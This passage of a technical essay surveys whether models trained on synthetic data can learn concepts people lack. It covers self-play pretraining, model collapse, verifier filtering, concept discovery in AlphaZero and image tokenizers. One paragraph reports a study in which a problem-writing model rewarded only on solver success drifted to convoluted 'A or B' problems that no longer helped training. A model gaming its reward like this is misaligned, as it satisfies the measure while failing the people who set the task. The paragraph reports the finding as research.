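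Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect. They tested the idea on rule 54, which also produces glider-like patterns. One network had to predict the final row directly, while another wrote out the intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity grew as computing power increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because that network had learned the short rule itself. The evidence comes from losses and program lengths, so the claim that the direct network represented gliders is an inference.

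The result also means that structure is new only relative to a particular learner. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes this point about simulated market crashes. A model given only the simulated prices has a lot of structure to learn, but if it is also given the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply.

Synthetic data like this can contain structure that nobody put there, such as gliders in the Game of Life. The claim that it can contain concepts people lack needs more evidence. People discovered gliders by watching the game on a board or screen, and one sentence is enough to describe a glider, so the concept could be put into human language even though it was once unknown.

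Predicting a text can also take more work than writing it. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author of a murder mystery can decide who did it, but a model that predicts the murderer's name before the detective reveals it has to work it out from the clues. In a controlled version, a program produced sequences of eight symbols using a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The model saw the sequence and only part of the table. It learned to use the visible entries and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. The program never had to estimate them because it had the full table.

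Even reordering existing data can teach a model more. Chess records normally list the moves and then the final position, which is easy to calculate from them. When Finzi and colleagues put the final position first, models had to infer the moves that led to it. These models learned more structure from the same games and were later better at judging which side was ahead.

### Self-play with no data at all

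If some programs produce much more learnable structure than others, a system could search for the good ones. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains one model to write data with high epiplexity for another. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went further and started with two untrained networks and no data. Each round of their method has four steps:

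1. A network called the generator writes a batch of short programs. The programming language has eight basic instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, repeat a passage, read a random number or output a number. Ten further symbols abbreviate common combinations. Any string of these symbols will run, so no program fails because of an error.
2. A universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation, runs each program within set limits. The output is a string of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255.
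3. A second network, the learner, trains on these bytes by next-token prediction.
4. The generator receives a reward for each program and becomes more likely to write programs like those that earned the most.

The system also reruns old programs and makes small changes to successful ones.

The reward was the hard part. Rewarding difficulty would fail, since a program that outputs random bytes is as difficult as possible and teaches nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that continue what the learner has recently been able to learn. In simplified form, the reward is

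$$r = \left| g \cdot (\theta_{\text{past}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \right|.$$

The vector g shows how the program's output would change the learner's parameters, θ_now is the current set of parameters, and θ_past is the set from halfway back through training. The product is large when the new change points in the direction the parameters have moved since θ_past. It is small for output the learner has already mastered, which barely changes the parameters, and for noise, which changes them in unrelated directions.

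The researchers chose this reward after trying several at small scale. With it, a learner of one million parameters reached a loss of 5.34 bits per byte on web text it had never trained on. A learner trained on randomly written programs scored 7.75, barely better than the 8 bits expected from guessing blindly among 256 values. Reversing the sign of the reward gave 10.62.

Cowsik and colleagues then increased the computing power and tested the learners on natural data, still without training on any. The loss L fell with computing power C roughly as

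$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b},$$

where E is a floor that more computing would not remove, and A and b come from fitting the results. A larger b means faster improvement. With b = 0.123, for example, ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. The table compares the fitted values with published ones for models that trained directly on each kind of data. Ranges for self-play come from two ways of storing the same kind of data.

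| Data | Self-play | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.066–0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Recorded speech | 0.141–0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Melodies | 0.249 | none found |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

Most of the self-play values are similar to the published ones or somewhat higher. DNA is the exception, with a value at least seven times as high, but this probably reflects the file's format more than biology. The DNA file uses only eight of the 256 possible byte values, for four letters in upper and lower case, and learning this cuts the loss from 8 bits to 3. The case also stays the same over long stretches, and learning that as well cuts the loss to little more than 2 bits. The learner with one million parameters had reached a loss of 2.29 bits.

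The value of b measures how fast a model improves, not how good it is. The 5.34 bits per byte on web text is very poor next to Llama 2, which compressed Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, or about 0.7 bits per byte. Cowsik and colleagues also used the losses on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so natural data slightly influenced the outcome. Their models all had fewer than 25 million parameters, while Chinchilla, the text model that compressed photographs, has 70 billion.

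Two comparisons show that the search mattered. When the researchers instead drew programs at random from the same language, with shorter ones more likely, the learners improved far more slowly. The researchers also trained learners on strings from random artificial grammars, which build long sequences out of nested parts. These learners did better than the self-play learners on text and code, where nesting is common, but much worse on images, music and speech.

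The researchers also searched the generator's programs for number sequences. Arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7 appeared in the first round. By round 512 the generator had also written programs for geometric, quadratic, cubic and Fibonacci sequences, all with numbers that wrap around after 255. A random sample of 164 million programs contained 1,526 arithmetic sequences and none of the other four types.

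Nobody had given the system any of these sequences, so it rediscovered some human mathematics on its own. But the researchers looked for five families they already knew, so their search, like a probe, would have missed any regularity the generator found that has no name in mathematics.

### Universal structure and contingent facts

Why should bytes from tiny programs help anyone predict photographs? Cowsik and colleagues suggest that natural data teaches two kinds of thing. Universal structure, such as copying, repetition and parts nested inside other parts, turns up in data from many sources. Contingent information is particular to one source, like the spelling of "Wednesday" or the colour of a robin's breast. They extend a standard formula for a model's loss to

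$$L = E + a\,N^{-p} + b\,D_u^{-q} + c\,D_c^{-r},$$

where N is the number of parameters, D_c the amount of contingent information and D_u the amount of universal structure that the model has learned from. The remaining letters are constants. Self-play can increase D_u but not D_c, so the loss falls towards a higher floor than it would with natural data.

The formula fits the results, but the experiments do not measure D_c and D_u separately, and the formula predicts the observed curve only if we assume that self-play finds universal structure at a suitable rate. The distinction between D_c and D_u is still sound. It agrees with the data processing inequality, which implies that a closed computation can't determine which of many possible worlds it is in.

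Universal structure in painting includes symmetry, repetition and gradual change across a surface, but not what a face looks like, how oil paint dries or which compositions people find restful. A general learner could pick up repeated and mirrored stretches of letters in a genome, but it could not learn from self-play which protein attaches to a given stretch or what a mutation does to the animal, because those facts depend on chemistry and the accidents of evolution. A model without any information from real paintings or genomes may develop useful ways of processing such data, but it has no way to form concepts about the subjects themselves.

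Simulators complicate this because some contingent facts can be written down briefly. The main laws of optics fit into a short program that can render any number of scenes with correct shadows and reflections. A model trained on those scenes could find regularities in lighting that no painter has singled out. But nobody has a comparably short program for what moves an audience, or for everything a gene does in a living cell.

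Universal structure also seems to help larger models. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on moving patterns before training them on language. Each pattern unfolded on a 12-by-12 grid whose cells had ten possible states. A small neural network with random settings determined how the cells changed, and the model had to infer a new rule for every sequence. After 164 million tokens of these patterns, models with up to three billion parameters learned text up to 1.6 times as fast and finished with up to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The patterns even worked better as initial training than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

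Lee and colleagues discarded the embeddings for the pattern tokens before language training began, so the benefit did not come from a vocabulary of patterns. When they reset different parts of the network, performance suffered most from resetting the attention layers, which let a model use information from earlier tokens. The models had evidently learned from synthetic data how to find rules in a sequence. This is a real skill, but it falls short of a new set of concepts for describing the world.

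### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own output risks getting worse, a problem known as model collapse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before it. They described an early stage, in which rare kinds of data disappear, and a late stage, in which the output no longer resembles the original data.

The early stage is easy to reproduce with a bag of marbles. Suppose 1% of the marbles are green. Someone draws 100 marbles, returning each one before drawing the next, and fills a new bag in the proportions drawn. The chance of drawing no green marbles is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and once green is gone it can't come back. Repeating this enough times will leave only one colour.

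Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still take the pessimistic view that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. They attribute collapse to three errors that accumulate over the generations: each model is trained on a limited sample, cannot represent the data perfectly, and is trained imperfectly.

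Later work corrected the more alarming predictions. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They also noted that researchers in the early experiments discarded all existing data after each generation and trained the next model only on fresh output, which developers do not do. Several studies found that when synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data, like keeping the first bag in the marble example, the average error stays bounded even as the real data becomes a vanishing share of the total.

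Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare data to disappear, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly. This matters because unfamiliar concepts may well depend on unusual cases. If the few experimental films disappear from a film model's training data, the model will not learn whatever could be learned only from them.

Repeated training on synthetic data can also introduce new errors. In one early experiment, later generations of a small language model produced text that the first generation would never have produced. A strange pattern in such output may be an accumulated error, so novelty alone is poor evidence of a discovery.

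### Where filtering leads

Developers rarely use synthetic data without checking it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of such checks in linear regression, where a model estimates a list of numbers θ* that relates inputs to outputs. In each round, the model generates data, a verifier filters it, and the model trains on what is left. The verifier has its own estimate of θ*, centred on a value θ_c, and accepts only data that is roughly consistent with that estimate.

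Yi and colleagues proved that the model ends up at θ_c, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center". After k rounds, the model's estimate θ_k satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise},$$

where θ₀ is the starting estimate and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term therefore shrinks with every round, and the noise fades if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up the process but does not change where it ends.

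For example, suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 10.5 and the model starts at 8. If each round halves the model's distance to the centre, it moves to 9.25, then 9.88, 10.19 and 10.34. Its error falls from 2 to about 0.12 and then climbs towards 0.5. Someone who stopped after two rounds would think the method was working very well. An unbiased verifier would bring the model to the true value, while one with a large bias would leave it further away than it started.

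Experiments with neural networks also showed early gains followed by a plateau. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then on its own output for 40 rounds. A second network, the verifier, had been trained on 60,000 real digits and selected the most realistic tenth of that output. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the model reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without the verifier, its digits deteriorated badly. The improvement came from information about real digits that the verifier already had.

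The theorem covers a simple model with a single correct answer, which a painting or a paragraph may not have. It also assumes that the verifier stays the same. Within those limits, it shifts attention from the generator to the verifier, because a model trained on filtered data can go beyond human concepts only if the verifier allows it.

**A person** who verifies synthetic data passes on their judgement, including judgement they can't explain. An art director might pick one picture in a thousand without being able to say why. A model trained on these choices could form a unit for a quality that has no name but that people still respond to. People can also approve of things they would never have thought of. But they are likely to reject anything whose value they can't see, and repeated selection narrows the range of outputs. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection by human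 preference drives a model towards whatever people rate highest and reduces diversity.

A proof checker is much less restrictive. It accepts any proof that follows the rules of logic, even one that no mathematician would have thought of or can follow, so filtering with it need not pull a model back to existing mathematics. Sheen and Zhou (2026) showed in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that when a verifier can measure errors exactly, the effect of the model's initial error can shrink by a constant factor in each round. They also found that a stricter filter can make things worse if only some of the model's parameters can change, because too few examples get through.

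However, a proof checker can't determine which true statements are worth proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write mathematical problems and another to solve them, and used the proof checker Lean to check the solutions. When the problem-writer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its problems became long and convoluted and stopped helping the solver. More than 80% of them eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B".

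The researchers fixed this with a third copy, the guide, which scored each problem for clarity and for relevance to a fixed set of unsolved problems. After 200 rounds, the seven-billion-parameter solver had solved more of that set than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts per problem. But the guide's standards came from people. Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems and adjusted the guide's instructions to correct the faults they found. Human taste therefore helped decide which problems the solver practised on, although only logic limited its proofs.

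**An experiment** differs from both because it brings in new facts about the world. If a model proposes a thousand changes to a gene and a laboratory tests them in living cells, the cells are a new source of information, so the data processing inequality doesn't limit the results to information the model already contained. A genome model could learn contingent facts this way that self-play can't supply, and the successful changes might have something in common that no biologist has noticed.

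Experiments are slow and expensive, though, and each one measures something specific. If the laboratory judges success by how brightly the cells glow, a model trained on the best results will become good at making cells glow. It would take a different experiment to find out whether the model has also learned anything about the gene's normal function.

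## Chess concepts found in a self-taught program

In chess, the rules serve as the verifier because they determine who has won, and applying them takes very little computation. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, mastered the game with no other guidance. It is not a language model, since it reads board positions instead of text, but it is an unusually clean case of learning from synthetic data because it played all its training games against itself. Human players supplied none of the ideas in its network, including any that people already had.

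AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position as input, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network is trained to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games, which improves the next search. The network's parameters start out random, so its first moves are effectively random too.

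### Human concepts without human games

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that chess players already use. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. For example, one rule gives one if the player to move has both bishops and zero otherwise, while "mobility" scores how freely the pieces can move. They took some of the rules from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with human ideas written into its code, and programmed another 116 themselves.

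For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They did this for every layer of the network and for many stages of its training. They also trained probes on the raw board, an untrained network and random labels to check that a high score reflected something AlphaZero had learned.

Many concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero's network until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then quickly became easier to read. The number and type of pieces were the first to affect its evaluation of positions, from about step 2,000. King safety and mobility became important much later. By step 128,000, the network's relative values for the pieces were close to those in beginners' books.

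Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reached a similar view before seeing the other results, by watching AlphaZero play against earlier versions of itself. The version from training step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. Later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king.

When the researchers retrained AlphaZero from a different random start, it developed human concepts in much the same way but preferred different opening moves. In one common position, one run gave a 92.8% probability to a knight move and another gave 89.2% to a pawn move, though experts consider the two moves about equally good. A single network's strong preference for a move can therefore result from chance in training.

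### Where the match was weak

Once AlphaZero was strong, Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier and longer version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that many of the concepts with low probe scores concerned pawns. The network may use such information early on and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

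Some mismatches came from differences in the two programs' designs. The researchers looked at the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often mid-exchange. AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures, whereas Stockfish handles them in its search. The difference was systematic, but it did not reflect a new idea about chess.

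The probes' scores typically stopped improving after the tenth of the network's 20 main layers. When the researchers split the activations into components without using labels, most components in later layers remained unexplained. Some of these could represent unfamiliar concepts, but the results don't show that any do.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Probes for six human concepts, including control of the centre, mostly scored 70–85% in early layers but only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The researchers call the later representations "alien", but a more ordinary explanation also fits. The last layers produce the move, which may no longer require a separate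 record of who controls the centre.

### Finding a concept without a label

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that such probes would miss. It defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represents it as a direction in the network's activations. For a direction v and a position's activations z, the dot product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present.

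They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever separated the two versions was probably something AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, the search supplied a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and others that it considered worse. The researchers then looked for the simplest direction that separated the good line from a worse one at every step:

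$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the good line and the worse line after t moves, and T is the length of the lines. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. The good line must also score higher than the worse one by some positive margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition.

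Suppose a network has only three activations, with values (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 0, 5) along the good line, and (1, 1, 2) and then (2, 3, 5) along the worse one. Only the first activation is higher in the good line at both steps, so the solution gives it a positive weight and ignores the other two. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one.

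Many directions fit a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branch off after one move, two moves and so on. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece.

### The teachability and novelty filters

Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar. To test whether a direction was a usable concept, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, in which it separated the good line from a worse one. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this early version on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, and tested it on the rest.

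In a control run, the same student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play would have. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

Students trained on prototypes also improved on random positions, and by more than students who had trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore have been good training material in general, so the gains cannot all be credited to one specific concept.

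The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues fed positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept from k directions of either kind:

$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i h_i\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i a_i\Big\|^2.$$

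The h's are directions from human games, the a's are directions from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that give the closest match. If the error is 0.3 with 100 human directions and 0.2 with 100 of AlphaZero's, the score is 0.1. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 per 1,000 candidates passed both stages.

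The two sets of games overlapped heavily. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. Both sets of activations came from AlphaZero's network. The filter can therefore show that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games, but it cannot rule out that a grandmaster has thought of it. A player may know an idea but avoid it because it seems too risky against a human opponent.

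### One concept on the board

In one test position, White is about to make its ninth move. A grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then drops back to e3.

The pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king, although it seems to have wasted a move. A few moves later, Black moves a knight, uncovering an attack on White's queen. White gives up the queen for the knight and then a bishop, trading nine points for six by the usual count. White is still better because of the pawn on h6, and would be losing without it.

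In a second position for the same concept, White quietly moves the queen to d2, preparing to gain space and open the position by sacrificing a pawn that shelters White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactical weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by moving pieces to better squares. They concede that the description may be incomplete and that the link between the positions may not be obvious.

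They also fitted a graph relating the concept to ideas that people have already labelled. The graph linked the concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links are clues to its meaning, but a coach could not teach the concept from them.

### The test with four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Schut and colleagues identified the players only by number.

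Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four positions per concept. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without a name or explanation for the concept. In the third, they tried to solve new positions for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

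| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players solved 25% of the positions before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. On the concept with the bishop move to g5, the player solved none of four positions before and two of four afterwards.

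The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls the gain statistically significant. That error looks too small, because even the most uniform gains that fit the published counts would give about 0.32 by the usual formula. With an error of 0.32, the average would still be more than two standard errors above zero, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. However, each concept has only four positions, so a single lucky guess moves a score by 25 percentage points.

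The players' comments suggest that they recognised the ideas as good chess. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and said that some contained "something new". One player described a plan as useful but "not natural". They also called the positions "very complicated", and one player said the idea was "hard to spot" even after seeing a solution.

### What else could explain the improvement

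The paper describes no control group for the human players. A fair comparison would have had other grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games and then take the same final test. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the players simply learned to distrust the obvious move after seeing a dozen surprising solutions.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players look for unusual moves anyway and are harder to influence in this way. That is plausible, though the players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style. The researchers could have separated the effect of general practice from that of learning a concept by testing each player on concepts they had not studied.

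The result also does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people. The first filter kept only concepts that another neural network could learn from a few examples. The rejected candidates may have included familiar ideas, quirks of single positions and concepts too difficult to teach this way, and the study's methods could not distinguish between them. The players' failure to improve on five concepts is also weak evidence, because they had only a few examples and limited time.

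### How new are the ideas?

Provoking a weakness, giving up a queen and regrouping pieces are old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues say what is new is how AlphaZero combines them and the positions where it applies them. They suggest that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches play more readily between the two sides of the board.

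The concepts therefore look more like new combinations of existing chess ideas than entirely new ideas. A combination can still be a discovery, since knowing when to give up a queen is harder than knowing that one can. Of the four grades of novelty, the best fit is an undiscovered concept, which nobody had before but people can learn. The evidence that people can learn these concepts comes from a small study without a control, and the evidence that nobody had them before rests largely on a comparison of games.

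The study doesn't show that the concepts are impossible to put into words. The researchers taught the players with examples because written explanations could have introduced mistakes, and nobody tested whether a good chess writer could have taught the same ideas in a page. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) calls the findings "superhuman chess concepts". "Superhuman" fits the program's playing strength but is too strong for the concepts, since grandmasters seem able to learn at least some of them.

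### Go players and language models

The best-known candidate for a machine concept in a game comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, surprised the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with the 37th move of the match's second game. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) suggests that the move may reflect a general concept that people don't yet understand. A single brilliant move is weak evidence for that, because AlphaGo could also have found the move through calculation specific to that position.

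Changes in how professionals play are more informative. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much different parts of the board depend on one another. They added an extra stone at random and used a Go program to see which groups of stones and disputed areas changed together. Their measure, "strategic tension", is high when one move can affect many areas at once.

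Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high. Players now leave more fights unresolved at the same time, and in this respect their games resemble those of a strong self-taught program. But the rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so earlier Go programs may have contributed, as may changes unrelated to computers. Even if professionals did learn this habit from machines, a single sentence can describe it.

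Researchers have tried inventing words for language models' concepts. They train a model to associate an invented word with a certain kind of answer and then ask it what the word means. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a case in which the invented word stood for single-sentence answers and the model offered "lack" as a synonym. This makes little sense to an English speaker, yet asking for "a lack answer" made the model's replies much shorter. People already had the concept of brevity, so only the link between the word and the behaviour was new to them.

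Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested whether language models could discover a concept that people already have but the models had not seen. Their models, about the size of GPT-2 (2019), learned arithmetic without zero. None worked out zero unaided, but they improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples, and models that had first trained on language needed about half as many examples. Results from models this small are weak evidence about what current models can discover. The experiment shows, however, that a network may be able to learn a concept from examples long before it can discover it unaided. A filter based on teaching measures only the ability to learn from examples.

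## How pictures and film become learned tokens

Researchers had to search AlphaZero's activations for the directions that represented its concepts. Many image models also have a codebook, an explicit list of units used to turn pictures into numbered tokens. Training fills the codebook with whatever helps the model rebuild pictures, so it is an obvious place to look for a visual vocabulary that nobody designed.

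### From a patch to a number

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the VQ-VAE, the model on which most of these codebooks build. It brings an older technique, vector quantisation, into a neural network and works in three steps:

1. A network called the encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector z.
2. The model compares z with every vector in the codebook and picks the nearest one. The token is that entry's number, k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖, where eⱼ is the j-th entry.
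3. A second network, the decoder, receives the chosen entries and rebuilds the picture from them.

Suppose the codebook has only three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the encoder turns a patch of sky into (0.9, 0.4). The squared distances from this vector to the entries are 0.17, 1.17 and 0.37, so the patch becomes token 1, the nearest entry. The decoder receives only (1, 0), not the original vector.

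The encoder, codebook and decoder train together to minimise

$$L = -\log p(x \mid e_k) + \|\text{sg}[z] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z - \text{sg}[e_k]\|^2,$$

where x is the original picture and sg means that training treats the value in brackets as a constant. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt picture. The second, the codebook loss, pulls the chosen entry towards the encoder's vector. The third, the commitment loss, pulls the vector towards the entry so that the encoder doesn't keep drifting away from the codebook. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 worked about equally well.

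Step 2 makes the encoder hard to train. Training calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the loss, but a tiny change in z usually leaves the same entry nearest, so the rebuilt picture stays the same and the encoder gets no signal. Training therefore calculates how the decoder's input should change and applies that correction directly to z. For example, if lowering the first number in (1, 0) would improve the picture, training lowers the 0.9 in the encoder's vector. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes this shortcut, called the straight-through gradient, as biased but effective.

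### Unused entries

An entry improves only when a patch selects it. In codebook collapse, entries that start far from every patch may never change, while a few that are selected often keep improving and attract more patches. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026), a study of vehicles that share sensor data, found that only four of 1,024 entries were still receiving significant updates by the eleventh pass through the data. A code that uses only four entries carries at most two bits per token, compared with a maximum of ten if it used all 1,024.

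One remedy for neglected codebook entries is to move them near recent patches, which improved the rebuilt pictures in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026). Counting the entries in use is not enough to detect the problem, because a model can use every entry and still assign nearly all patches to one of them, as *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) points out. Codebook size is therefore a poor guide to how many visual distinctions a model makes.

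### How much a picture token holds

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with eight bits each for red, green and blue, takes up 256 × 256 × 3 × 8 = 1,572,864 bits. One widely used tokeniser, the part of a system that turns pictures into tokens, uses one of 1,024 possible tokens for each square of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns the picture into 256 tokens of ten bits each, or 2,560 bits, about 614 times fewer.

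This comparison leaves out the decoder, which has learned what pictures usually look like and can fill in a lot of missing detail. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed views of rooms in a simulated 3D environment into only three tokens, 27 bits in all. The rebuilt pictures kept the layout of the room and the nearby walls, but the model made up the surface textures. In a similar experiment with recorded speech, the rebuilt recordings kept the words but changed the intonation. The model was trained without labels for rooms or words, yet when bits were limited it kept roughly what a person would have kept.

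### Tokens that describe a whole picture

Each token in a grid mostly describes one place in the picture. *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (Yu, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduces TiTok, a tokeniser that describes an entire picture with 32 tokens, none of them tied to a location. Each token is one of 4,096 possible entries, so a picture takes 384 bits. This shorter code makes the reconstruction less accurate. On a standard measure of how closely the pixels match the original, where higher is better, TiTok scores 15.6, while a newer tokeniser that uses 8,192 bits per picture scores 23.05 (*Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation*, 2026).

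Whole-picture tokens are better candidates for concepts, since one could describe the mood or lighting of a scene. Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, examined what TiTok's 32 positions control. They grouped photographs by properties such as lighting and found that, for several properties, only a few positions differed much between groups. They then copied the token at one of those positions from one photograph into another. Background blur, lighting and sharpness carried over to almost any picture, even when the source was an abstract test image. The pose of an animal or person carried over only sometimes.

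These tokens pass the test of reuse for overall appearance. They work rather like the boxes on a form, with one box always used for lighting. The researchers chose these properties in advance, and they are familiar to any photographer.

In other whole-picture codes, the tokens are more dependent on each other. *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026) notes that a token's effect can depend heavily on the other tokens, and trains a tokeniser on swapped tokens so that new mixtures still produce valid pictures. Tokens can therefore be made to combine, but here people made that a goal of training.

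### Tokens trained for meaning

A tokeniser trained only to rebuild pixels need not distinguish golden fur from dry grass if the two look alike. *VoT* (2026) calls the tokens of early systems "compressed pixel fragments", and *EvoTok* (2026) reports that models built on such tokens often struggle to understand pictures.

*Image Understanding Makes for A Good Tokenizer for Image Generation* (2024) compared two codebooks on photographs of golden retrievers, pirate ships, valleys and sea anemones. One was trained to rebuild pictures, and several categories shared each of its entries. The other was trained to reproduce the features of a network that had learned to understand images, and its entries were grouped by category.

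Newer tokenisers try to preserve both meaning and detail. *WinTok* (2026) uses separate sets of tokens because meaning and detail compete for space in a single set. The number of bits per picture also matters a great deal. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) found that a large model with enough bits remains competitive with strong models that use continuous vectors, even at reading documents.

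This trend makes an alien visual code less likely. The survey *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026) explains that many of the networks that supply the "meaning" were trained by matching pictures to written descriptions. Human categories therefore enter the codebook through the captions.

### Words, pictures and video in one sequence

Once a picture is a row of numbers, a language model can predict those numbers the same way it predicts words. A training example might contain the words "a red barn in snow", a marker that opens a picture, and then 256 picture tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) treats several kinds of data this way and proposes the strict standard that any question about the picture should get the same answer from the tokens as from the original. *dNaViT* (2026) points out that putting words and picture tokens in one sequence doesn't by itself ensure this, since the picture tokens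 may still have lost meaning or detail.

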